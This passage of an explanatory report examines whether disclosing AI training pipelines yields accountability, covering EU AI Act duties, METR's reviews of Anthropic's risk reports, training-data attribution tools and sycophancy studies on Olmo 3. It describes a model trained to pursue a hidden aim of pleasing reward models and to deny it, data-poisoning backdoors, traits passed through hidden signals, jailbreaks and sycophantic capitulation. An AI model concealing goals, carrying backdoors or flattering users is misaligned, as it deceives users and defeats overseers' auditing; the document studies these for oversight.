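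The practice extends beyond Anthropic. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). All of this access depends on the companies' consent.

### Documents owed to regulators

European law does not wait for consent. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, a category that includes the large language models behind chatbots. Under Article 53, a developer must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. An annex lists the minimum contents:

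- the model's architecture and number of weights;
- the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them;
- the type and origin of the data, and how the developer obtained, selected and filtered it;
- the computing power and training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption.

Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also document their evaluation results and adversarial testing. The Act presumes this risk when a model's training uses more than a certain amount of computation.

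Together these describe most of the training pipeline in writing. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and request technical access that can include source code. The Commission can then require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

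It is unclear whether the AI Office can demand access to a model's training corpus. Article 74 of the EU AI Act explicitly gives access to training datasets to the national authorities that supervise high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Articles 91 and 92 do not mention datasets, so the AI Office would have to argue that it needed the data to judge compliance.

The documentation duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had its enforcement power for four months, which is too short a time to judge the system. Outsiders may find it hard to judge later too, because Article 78 obliges officials to protect the trade secrets they receive.

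Under the Act, publication also partly substitutes for inspection. A developer that releases a model under a free and open licence, with its weights, architecture and usage information, does not have to prepare the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. It must still publish a summary of its training data, but not the data itself. The AI Office may therefore start with less information about the pipeline of a smaller open-weight model than it could demand from a closed developer.

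### Finding a planted aim

Whether inspectors find anything depends on what they can see. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this at Anthropic by giving a model a secret aim and asking researchers to discover it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025).

The experimenters trained their model on fictional documents describing biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning. One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases. It also exploited others they had never reinforced, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing the scorer. The experimenters also trained it not to admit this.

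Four teams who knew nothing of the aim then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the aim. Their methods included searching the data, provoking the model with unusual prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, much as a paying customer can, did not find the aim.

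The result fits the view that inspectors need to see inside the pipeline, but the test was small. Only one team had restricted access, so its failure may partly reflect luck or skill. The search was also easier than a real one, because the training data contained documents that spelled out the biases. A developer that gives a model a bad habit by accident is unlikely to leave an explanation in the data. The experiment also compared kinds of access, not inspectors with the public, and anyone could have run the same searches if Anthropic had published the weights and data. The result still helps the case for confidential inspection, because a company may grant this access to a few people when it would not give it to the public.

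### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews are a test on real models. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic assessed the danger from its models' misalignment as low. Six months earlier it had said "very low", as a security blogger notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version, including material that Anthropic had removed from the public one. Their best guess agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

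Examples withheld from the public version led the inspectors to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is perhaps the best evidence that confidential inspection can add something. It also shows that a selective release can mislead even a careful reader, which is an argument for publishing more.

The review was light. The reviewers worked only from a document that Anthropic had written and did not have the employee-like access that METR gained that month. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not alter their conclusions.

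Two reports in November drew on more evidence. METR had spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also gave the kind of warning one would hope for from an inspector, saying it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

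Inspection can also make a company revise its claims. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR published both its original review and an updated one, in which it anticipated changes to the public report.

### Who chooses the inspector

The obvious objection is that the company under inspection picks its inspectors and sets their terms. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. A more serious problem is that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

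Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR lives on donations and accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose as another evaluator, is less financially independent, because Anthropic pays it directly and already runs a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

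Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. Gyges is right about this, but the complaint is about voluntary inspection and is much weaker where the law appoints the inspector, as the AI Act can. American states are moving in that direction more slowly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) proposed legal protection for third-party evaluators as part of a "trust but verify" approach. Such protection could help evaluators whom a company would never have invited. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

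The other objection, that the public cannot check the inspectors, is harder to meet. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this "makes it harder for others to check METR's work" but defended the choice. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe in general terms what it had to leave out. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check whether the evidence supports the estimate. METR also acknowledged disagreement among its own staff.

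A second inspector with the same access could narrow the gap by repeating the first one's checks. So far METR is the only evaluator in Anthropic's highest tier. The AI Office could ask for the redacted evidence if needed to enforce the Act, but it too would have to keep the trade secrets from the public.

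## The case that disclosure does not produce accountability

Advocates of publication and advocates of confidential inspection disagree about who should see a training pipeline, but both expect that someone who sees it can then hold its maker to account. A third group, mostly scholars of law, public administration and technology, doubts this. Few of them oppose disclosure, but they think its supporters often mistake it for accountability.

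### The parts of accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of the European Union's institutions, gives a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the audience that judges it. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a journalist. Accountability in this sense requires an identifiable actor and a standard for judging its conduct. Bovens considers courts the clearest case because the law spells out their standards.

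For Bovens, the consequences of being held to account need not be legal. They can include bad publicity, or an ombudsman's report that leads a parliament to act. The possibility of a sanction, even if no one imposes it, is enough to distinguish being held to account from merely providing information. But the actor must feel obliged to explain itself to a particular forum. Bovens therefore calls open government an important prerequisite for accountability but says transparency alone is not enough, since it doesn't guarantee that any particular forum will examine what is disclosed.

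Suppose a non-profit publishes a model with its weights, its training corpus, the larger pool it drew the corpus from, and its filtering code. A teacher who runs a website of Somali children's stories compares the pool with the corpus and finds that a quality filter discarded nearly all of the stories. She can prove this and knows who is responsible, but the non-profit doesn't have to answer her letter. No law or professional code says how much Somali a corpus should contain, so she can call the filter unfair but cannot show that it broke a rule. No regulator has grounds to act, and no journalist is interested. Although the model is fully open, she has only one of the four parts of accountability, the actor.

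A closed developer can be accountable even though the public sees very little of its pipeline. The EU's AI Act provides all four parts of accountability, with the AI Office as the forum.

Sometimes even the actor is hard to identify. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that outsiders cannot tell who was responsible. Courts often hold the whole organisation responsible instead. That works less well for a pipeline that draws on several organisations, as Olmo 3's does by using web pages from Common Crawl and text from other companies' models. Zingg and colleagues point out that if someone finds a malicious document in such a corpus, it is hard to prove that the developer put it there, because anyone could have planted it on the web before the developer collected it.

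### Three older criticisms, applied to language models

The best-known criticisms of transparency predate today's chatbots and apply unevenly to a model trained on trillions of words. In "Seeing without Knowing" (2016), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise transparency as an ideal. According to the summary in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025), they argue that it confuses seeing a system with knowing it, and wrongly assumes that the system will stay the same while people examine it. They also think visibility can do harm, for example by giving onlookers false confidence about something too complex to understand.

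*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) applies this criticism to language models and adds that disclosure can shift the burden of checking a model onto its users. For example, if a hospital adopts a fully open model and later finds that the model gives some patients bad advice, the developer can reply that the hospital could have checked the training data.

The objection that a system can change after it is disclosed applies to closed models, but it is weaker for a fully open one, whose weights and checkpoints stay as published. However, the gap between seeing a system and understanding it has grown. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 30,000 years to read Olmo 3's pre-training mix. Search tools make reading it all unnecessary, but they find only what someone thought to look for.

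In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, describes them this way: an organisation may conceal how its system works, a reader may lack the training to understand it, or the system's mathematics may not match any reasoning a person could follow. Burrell's main point was that different kinds of opacity need different remedies, an idea that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends to AI governance. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) suggests that systems that can explain their decisions could help with the lack of training and the mathematics, but finds secrecy harder to solve.

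Publishing a training pipeline ends concealment, provided the published material is genuine, but it doesn't directly make the model's mathematics easier to interpret, and most people understand no more than before. For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. Only 29% of the users knew of or had used system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks, compared with 73% of the builders. Current transparency practices met the needs of 28% of users and 53% of builders very well, according to their answers. In a follow-up discussion, one user asked about AI companies: "Who is going to hold them responsible?"

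The survey recruited mostly through an online panel and personal contacts, so the percentages are rough. Not knowing about system cards matters less than it seems, because most people don't read company accounts either and rely on analysts who do. But Zingg and colleagues note that auditing an open model takes a lot of expertise, which limits how many people can do it for everyone else.

The third criticism comes from law and computer science. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that when computers choose whose taxes to audit or who gets a visa, disclosing the source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that the decisions are fair.

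Disclosure is insufficient partly because most people cannot read code, and even experts struggle to predict from it what a program will do. With machine learning, the code contains only the method of learning, while the rule that makes the decisions comes from the data. Disclosure also does not show that an official followed the disclosed procedure. In the American diversity visa lottery, which picks winners at random, a corrupt official could rerun a fair lottery program until the favoured names came up, and the published code would look the same.

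Disclosure is sometimes unnecessary because an agency can use cryptography to prove that it followed a rule without revealing the rule. The agency first publishes a "commitment", a string of characters that fixes the rule in advance but keeps it secret. It then uses a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing the underlying information, to show that it applied that rule in every case. Kroll and colleagues call this consistency "procedural regularity", and they acknowledge that a bad rule can also be applied consistently.

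A fully open model partly addresses the complaint about code, because its maker also publishes the data and the weights. The weights are the decision rule itself, and anyone can run them, but people still cannot read them. The lottery problem also remains, because training involves chance. A developer could train several versions and release its favourite, and the published pipeline would be equally consistent with all of them.

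The claim that disclosure is unnecessary does not apply well to language models. The cryptographic tools prove that an official followed a rule written beforehand, but nobody writes a rule for each of a chatbot's answers. Similar proofs could in principle show that a particular corpus produced a particular set of weights, but Zingg and colleagues consider them too expensive for now.

None of this excuses developers. *The fallacy of inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) rejects the idea that algorithms are beyond understanding. In a footnote to the earlier article, Kroll and his co-authors observe that choosing an uninterpretable system over an interpretable one is a design decision. A forum can therefore ask the developer what it tested, what it knew and why it released the model anyway. Bovens's definition concerns such conduct, and a record of decisions may be more useful than the corpus for answering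 these questions.

### Why models are not like open-source software

Supporters of open models often borrow the argument from open-source software that if enough people read the code, someone will notice each bug. In October 2026, Zingg and colleagues at ETH Zürich, one of the makers of Apertus, argued that the comparison fails even for models whose makers publish everything.

The argument overstates the benefits of disclosure even for software. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* cites Heartbleed, a flaw that went unnoticed for two and a half years in public code that hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on for security. Zingg and colleagues also cite research that found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number and severity of flaws. They focus on the most that users of software can do, and find four ways in which users of models can do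 less.

One argument is that a model's training is hard to reproduce. Someone who doubts that a program came from its published source code can often rebuild it in a controlled setting and compare the two files bit by bit. To check a model this way, a sceptic would have to repeat the training, which few can afford. Even then the new weights would almost certainly differ, because large training runs don't give exactly the same result twice. Outsiders can repeat part of the training as an approximate check, but this is much weaker than comparing two files.

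Models are also difficult to patch. A programmer can usually fix a security hole in ordinary software by changing a few lines of code, and app stores and automatic updates then deliver the fix. Developers have no equally reliable way to correct a model. Further training may leave the fault in place or make it harder to detect, and retraining from scratch is expensive. Even a retrained model may produce harmful text that appeared nowhere in its data. A new version reaches only those who install it, and it may not work for people who have modified their copy. So a forum could order a repair that the developer cannot deliver.

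A software flaw mostly harms the people and companies that run the software, along with their customers. They have a reason to install the fix, and each installation leaves attackers with fewer targets. A jailbroken model, one that a user has tricked into ignoring its safety training, can harm people who have never used it. Zingg and colleagues give the example of someone who uses such a model to learn how to make a biological weapon. That person has no reason to install a safer version, and the victims gain nothing if everyone else installs it. The victims may also have trouble holding anyone to account, because they have no dealings with the developer.

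The last difference is that models are hard to interpret. Programmers write software for other people to read and maintain, so a reviewer can connect a passage of code to what the program does. Nobody can do this reliably with a model's weights, and the training corpus is too large to search thoroughly. A handful of documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, and an attacker can disguise those documents. Zingg and colleagues concede that low interpretability also hinders attackers, who cannot easily predict the effect of what they plant.

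Patching and harm to third parties are arguments against releasing the weights, since a closed developer can still restrict its model. They give a developer that has already released the weights little reason to keep the data private. Problems with reproducibility and interpretability bear more directly on full publication, because they limit what outsiders can learn from the data and code. Zingg and colleagues say these problems limit confidential auditors too. An evaluator inside the company during training, as some now are at Anthropic, could at least watch which data goes in.

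Zingg and colleagues make a good case for their main claim, that openness does not remove the need to trust the developer. They accept that it helps with accountability in more modest ways, by letting regulators check whether a published pipeline follows the rules and investigators trace a faulty dataset to its supplier. The argument that many readers will catch problems does hold for the ordinary code in a pipeline, such as the scripts that load data, where researchers have found malicious code in some published models.

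### Deterrence

Publication may improve developers' behaviour even if outsiders seldom catch anyone. A company that knows others can search its corpus has a reason to leave out pirated books. Bovens expects actors to anticipate the judgement of those they answer to and adjust. When school inspectors in Britain and the Netherlands put their reports online, he saw little evidence that many parents acted on them, but school principals increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public.

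Zingg and colleagues doubt that this works when detection is unlikely. In the simplest model, a developer that cares only about the expected payoff cheats if G > pL, where G is what it gains by cheating, p the chance that someone catches it and L what it would then lose. Publishing the pipeline raises p by very different amounts:

- If a corpus contains a well-known novel, p is close to 1, because anyone can search for it.
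- If the developer has planted a backdoor using a few disguised documents, p barely rises.
- If it has published a false corpus, p stays low as long as nobody can repeat the training exactly.

So publication should discourage carelessness and open disregard for the rules much more than deliberate deception. A university or a national laboratory has a reputation to lose, so L may be large enough for a small p to matter, but this seems less plausible for a company that expects to make billions.

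A developer can also reduce p by publishing nothing. Zingg and colleagues report that legal uncertainty about training data has already led to a decline in published corpora. When disclosure is voluntary, punishing developers for what they disclose can deter disclosure instead of misconduct. This is a reason to make disclosure compulsory, at least for facts that could be grounds for a lawsuit.

### Whether accountability can do without disclosure

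Most supporters of disclosure agree that it isn't enough but argue that accountability is impossible without it. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which grades developers on what they reveal, treats transparency as a prerequisite for public accountability but concedes that organisations often keep their bad practices unless the public or a government pressures them. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) adds that disclosure has to involve outside experts, independent auditors and the people affected. Smith and colleagues report that developers' scores on the index fell by an average of 17 points from 2024 to 2025.

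This reply is right that a forum cannot judge conduct it knows nothing about. But a regulator can review confidential records, so the reply supports full publication only when the forum is the press or the public.

Bommasani and colleagues sensibly recommend that California combine several measures. Companies would publish information about their models, and independent evaluators would verify their claims. Protected whistleblowers could reveal what companies leave out, and a reporting system would collect evidence of harm after release. These measures would address several of the weaknesses sceptics identify, including the possibility that a company publishes a false corpus. They would not help the teacher with the Somali stories, who already has her evidence. She needs a rule about which languages a corpus should include, and somebody with the power to enforce it.

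## Whether outsiders can explain a model's behaviour from its data and weights

The teacher with the Somali stories only had to show what a developer did to its corpus. Explaining why the finished model answers as it does is harder, because it means finding a cause, something about the training that would have changed the model's behaviour if it had been different. Methods that look for such causes are called training data attribution, though the easiest one to use only looks for resemblances.

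### Matching an answer to the corpus word for word

On Ai2's website, a user can ask an Olmo model a question and press a button to see which phrases in the answer also occur in the model's training data, along with the documents that contain them. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) explains how this tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about four and a half seconds.

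OLMoTrace relies on an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. All copies of a phrase therefore sit next to each other, and a computer can find them by repeatedly halving the range, as a person finds a word in a dictionary. For 4.6 trillion tokens, this takes about 42 halvings. If the corpus doesn't contain the whole phrase, the passage that shares the longest opening with it is next to where the phrase would appear, so one search from each point in the answer finds the longest match starting there.

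Most matches are stock phrases. To find more interesting ones, the tool multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match, which gives a very small product for long phrases with rare words. It keeps the matches with the smallest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer as a whole.

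Tracing a model's output to its training data can explain unexpected behaviour. Ai2's *Going beyond open data* describes a 13-billion-parameter model that told a user its knowledge ended in August 2023, although its pre-training text stopped in December 2022. OLMoTrace found post-training examples that contained the later date, and Ai2 removed such dates from the data for its 32-billion-parameter model.

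OLMoTrace was less helpful to the software developer Simon Willison in November 2025, when he asked Olmo 3 Think for a conference biography of himself. The model falsely wrote that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. Among other phrases, OLMoTrace matched "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a page about another man in New York. None of the documents it highlighted had anything to do with Willison.

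The page about the other man shows that the phrase is common in biographies, but it doesn't explain why the model connected Willison with Cohere. The model would almost certainly have made the same mistake if it had been trained without that page. The error more likely came from many passages that mention software, start-ups and AI companies in similar ways, and a search for exact wording can't find an association that no document states. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of an answer, or even as evidence for it. Ai2 was less careful in its Olmo 3 announcement, where it promised that tracing would show users "why".

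OLMoTrace can also miss a true source whose wording differs slightly from the model's output. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens but fell far behind another method on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because each new name breaks the match into fragments that occur in many other files.

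Even a pattern across many matches can mislead. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced a model's moral judgements and found that answers in languages other than English had more of their matches in the later training stages. The model may have learned more of its morals in those stages, but the paper also suggests that they contain more text phrased like moral reasoning, wherever the model acquired the underlying knowledge.

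### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions address causes directly. As *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* puts the question, how would the model's weights, and so its outputs, change if one more text joined the training set? Nobody can afford to retrain a model for each document to find out, so the method estimates the change from gradients. A gradient is a list with one number for each weight, giving the direction and strength of the push that a text exerts on that weight in training. In simplified form:

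influence of document d on answer q ≈ g(q) · H⁻¹ g(d)

Here g(d) is the gradient for the document and g(q) the gradient for the answer. The score is positive if they point the same way, meaning that training on the document made the answer more likely, and negative if they point in opposite directions. For a model with two weights, and leaving H out, an answer gradient of (2, 1) and a document gradient of (3, 0) give a score of 2×3 + 1×0 = 6, while a document gradient of (−1, 1) gives −1. H measures how sharply the model's errors change as the weights move, and its inverse corrects for some directions mattering more than others.

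H has an entry for every pair of weights, or 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion weights, so researchers approximate it. With approximations, they have applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* searched an entire corpus of 160 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion weights. Olmo 3's pre-training mix is about 37 times the size of that corpus.

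Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) at Georgia Tech used the method in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* to investigate which parts of Olmo 3's corpus support the 7-billion-weight model's ability to reason about people. The corpus contains about 1.26 billion documents after deduplication. The team's software sorted the web pages and PDFs by topic and format into 576 categories (24 topics times 24 formats), such as question-and-answer forums about social life. The team drew up to 10,000 documents from each category, 5.68 million in all, or about 0.45% of the corpus.

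They then scored every sampled document against the questions in four benchmarks and averaged the scores within each category, because single-document scores are too noisy to trust. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning. The other two are parts of a large exam called MMLU and test factual knowledge, one of the social sciences and the other of science and mathematics.

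SocialIQA's pattern of influence across the 576 categories had a correlation of at most 0.22 with that of any other benchmark, while the other three were much more similar to one another. Literature, writing about social life and customer-support pages favoured social reasoning, whereas technical documentation favoured the other three benchmarks. Knowledge of social science drew on much the same text as knowledge of physics. The strongest category for SocialIQA was customer support about literature, an odd combination that may partly reflect how the classifier labels pages.

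These are estimates, so the team also ran a removal test. It used "unlearning", a short extra round of training that makes a model worse at chosen text, rather than retraining the model without the documents. It compared the damage from unlearning the most influential documents in a topic with the damage from unlearning random documents from the same topic. For SocialIQA, unlearning the influential documents did clearly more damage. The difference was weak for science and mathematics knowledge and undetectable for social science. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the influential documents did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes only the SocialIQA success.

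One clear success in four is a modest result. The sorting scheme covered only web pages and PDFs, so the analysis left out code, mathematics and reference works, which made up about 13% of the documents. These are plausible sources of scientific ability, which may be one reason the method did worse on that ability. Unlearning is also an imperfect substitute for removing the data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that a suppressed ability can return when the model trains on other facts, and that unlearning can leave gaps in related knowledge.

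The project took about 37,000 hours on high-end chips, which would cost $74,000 at $2 an hour. A university group with a grant can afford that, but someone with a question about a single answer cannot. The sample is also too small for such questions, since it probably left out the document that mattered most to any one answer. Still, nobody could have done the study with the weights alone, because the calculation also requires the documents.

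Outsiders with the data and checkpoints can also run an experiment instead of relying on an estimate. Ai2's *Studying how models learn* (2025) describes how researchers led from KAIST, a South Korean university, restarted Olmo's training from public checkpoints and inserted new facts about every 100 steps. They left the rest of each batch unchanged, so they could attribute any difference to the insertion. The model's confidence in a fact jumped when the fact appeared and then faded until it appeared again. Exact repetition made the model memorise and forget quickly, while paraphrases slowed the forgetting. This is much better causal evidence than any score, but it concerns facts that the researchers planted and doesn't show where the model's existing habits came from.

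### Tracing odd habits to groups of examples

Explaining an assistant's habits is easier, because it imitates only hundreds of thousands or a few million examples in post-training. Ai2's Tülu 3 learned from about 940,000. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers assemble this data in chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, and that models also pick up accidental patterns in the chunks. For example, when a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13.

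Their first tool, SURF, searches for such failures. The user describes a fault in words, such as contradicting people who are right. SURF chooses up to five features from a long list of those a question might have, such as being in Russian or demanding a yes or no. It has a language model write a question with those features and sends it to the model under test. A second language model scores the reply from 0 to 100 for the fault. Features of high-scoring questions are more likely to be chosen in the next round, so the search gradually finds combinations that trigger the fault. SURF also works on closed models, and the team found misplaced behaviour in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

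TURF, the second tool, looks for the cause and needs the training data. It works in four steps:

1. In advance, a language model describes every training question and every training answer in ten short phrases each, and the software groups the question phrases into 25,000 clusters.
2. Given a bad reply, TURF picks out the phrase that best captures what was wrong with it.
3. It finds the 1,000 most similar answer phrases in the training data and counts which features the matching questions share.
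4. The most common of these features that also appears in the user's question is the suspected trigger.

In Tülu 3, this produced explanations that few people would have guessed. The model sometimes answered ordinary questions with computer code if they used formal words. TURF found that 831 of the 1,000 matches came with questions in "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary". "Elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. Another 220 examples train the model to say that Ai2 made it, and it also said that Ai2 had made other companies' models. In about 250 examples, the answer rejects a false claim about an inventor, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 learned from the wording of these questions to deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

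In the inventors case, Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by training models on altered data. This is the best evidence so far that outsiders can explain a model's behaviour from published data. The explanations are specific, and once someone has proposed one, anyone can check the pattern with a text search. The team could also find faults in the closed models, but could only guess what in the training had caused them.

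TURF has so far been applied only to single exchanges and to examples the model was trained to imitate. How preference training and reinforcement learning change a model's habits remains unclear. The method also assumes that a language model can describe the relevant feature in words.

### Traits that a reader cannot see in the text

Sometimes nobody can explain a model's behaviour from its data and weights. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a "teacher" model that preferred owls and wrote sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that broadly harmful behaviour can also pass from teacher to student this way. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler and He, 2026) reports the same effect in ordinary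 prose. A model told to love a particular animal paraphrased unrelated text, and training on the paraphrases raised a student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. Gisler and He conclude that inspecting content cannot detect such transmission.

A teacher model can pass a preference to a student through unrelated data, such as numbers, but only when the two start from the same or nearly the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation: the preference shifts the teacher's numbers in a way specific to its own weights, so only a student with very similar weights will learn the preference from them. Other models wrote more than half of Olmo 3's mid-training data, but numbers written by Qwen, for example, should not give Olmo a hidden preference for owls.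 The concern is greater when a company trains a model on text from an earlier version of that model.

The effect may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it in open models only when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. When they trained all the weights, it disappeared. It also depended on the prompt. One student, trained with Qwen's standard system prompt on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals. Without that prompt, it did so in 13%, compared with 9% before training. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI doesn't say how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether Nief and colleagues' explanation applies to those results.

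Preference training is a more worrying example because it involves a real pipeline. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They put factual questions to the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 and, when it answered correctly, objected with remarks such as "Are you sure?". The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after training on example answers, and 32% of the time after preference training.

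Reading the preference data does not reveal the cause of the sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples are conversations with more than one turn. In 11 of them the user corrects a fact, and none shows the assistant giving in. The preferred answers agree with users no more often than the rejected ones. The team then tried a leading attribution method, which in earlier work had reduced a different fault by 63% by discarding 30,000 pairs. Discarding 60,000 pairs made no real difference to the sycophancy. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, since a random 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full effect.

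The cause was the choice of models that wrote the answers. For about half of the pairs, Ai2 took the better answer from the large Qwen3 model and the worse one from the tiny version, and the large one is 22.5 times as sycophantic on the same test. Blank and colleagues trained 15 new students with different pairs of teachers. If s₁ is the sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the better answers and s₂ the rate of the other, ln(s₁/s₂) accounted for 76% of the variation among the students. They also trained a student on the Qwen pairs with the labels swapped, so that the tiny model's answers counted as better. That student's sycophancy rate was 0.6%, compared with 35% under the original labels.

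The text was identical in both cases, so examining the answers alone could not have predicted the difference. The trait also passed from Qwen to Olmo, which do not share starting weights. The explanation came from the published pipeline's recipe, which listed which models wrote which answers. The documentation for Tülu 3's preference data doesn't identify the writer of each answer, so the team could not calculate the teachers' average sycophancy. A developer could therefore publish every training example and still withhold the information needed to explain the model's behaviour.

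### Which stage of training a trait comes from

With open checkpoints, outsiders can use a simpler method, testing the model after each training stage to see when a behaviour appears. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, did this for sycophancy in Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 and came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Blank and colleagues. On all three of their benchmarks, the models' scores after training on example answers were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. They therefore blame developers' choice of data more than human preferences.

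Both teams tested the same Olmo 3 checkpoints, with these results (in percent):

| Sycophancy test on Olmo 3 7B | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct multiple-choice answer when the user objects (Blank and colleagues) | Not tested | 12 | 32 | About the same |
| Drops a correct mathematical or medical answer after a rebuttal (Yang and colleagues) | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
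| Sides with the user's stated opinion (Yang and colleagues) | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Flatters or spares the user in personal advice (Yang and colleagues) | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

The first two tests measure nearly the same thing, yet preference training adds 20 points on one and 3.3 on the other. The rebuttals in Yang and colleagues' test escalate to arguments with citations, and the model gave in to them more than half of the time even before preference training, which left less room for an increase. Short objections may also be better at exposing a small change in the model's willingness to give in. Both tests are valid, but which training stage appears to have made Olmo 3 sycophantic depends on the test used.

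Yang and colleagues also tried to trace the trait to particular datasets. They found a "sycophancy direction" in each model, a pattern of internal activity that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Example answers activated it about as strongly as preference data, and Olmo 3 was trained on 17 times as many of them. I would not give this much weight for Olmo 3, because adding the direction to the model's activity hardly changed its behaviour.

 

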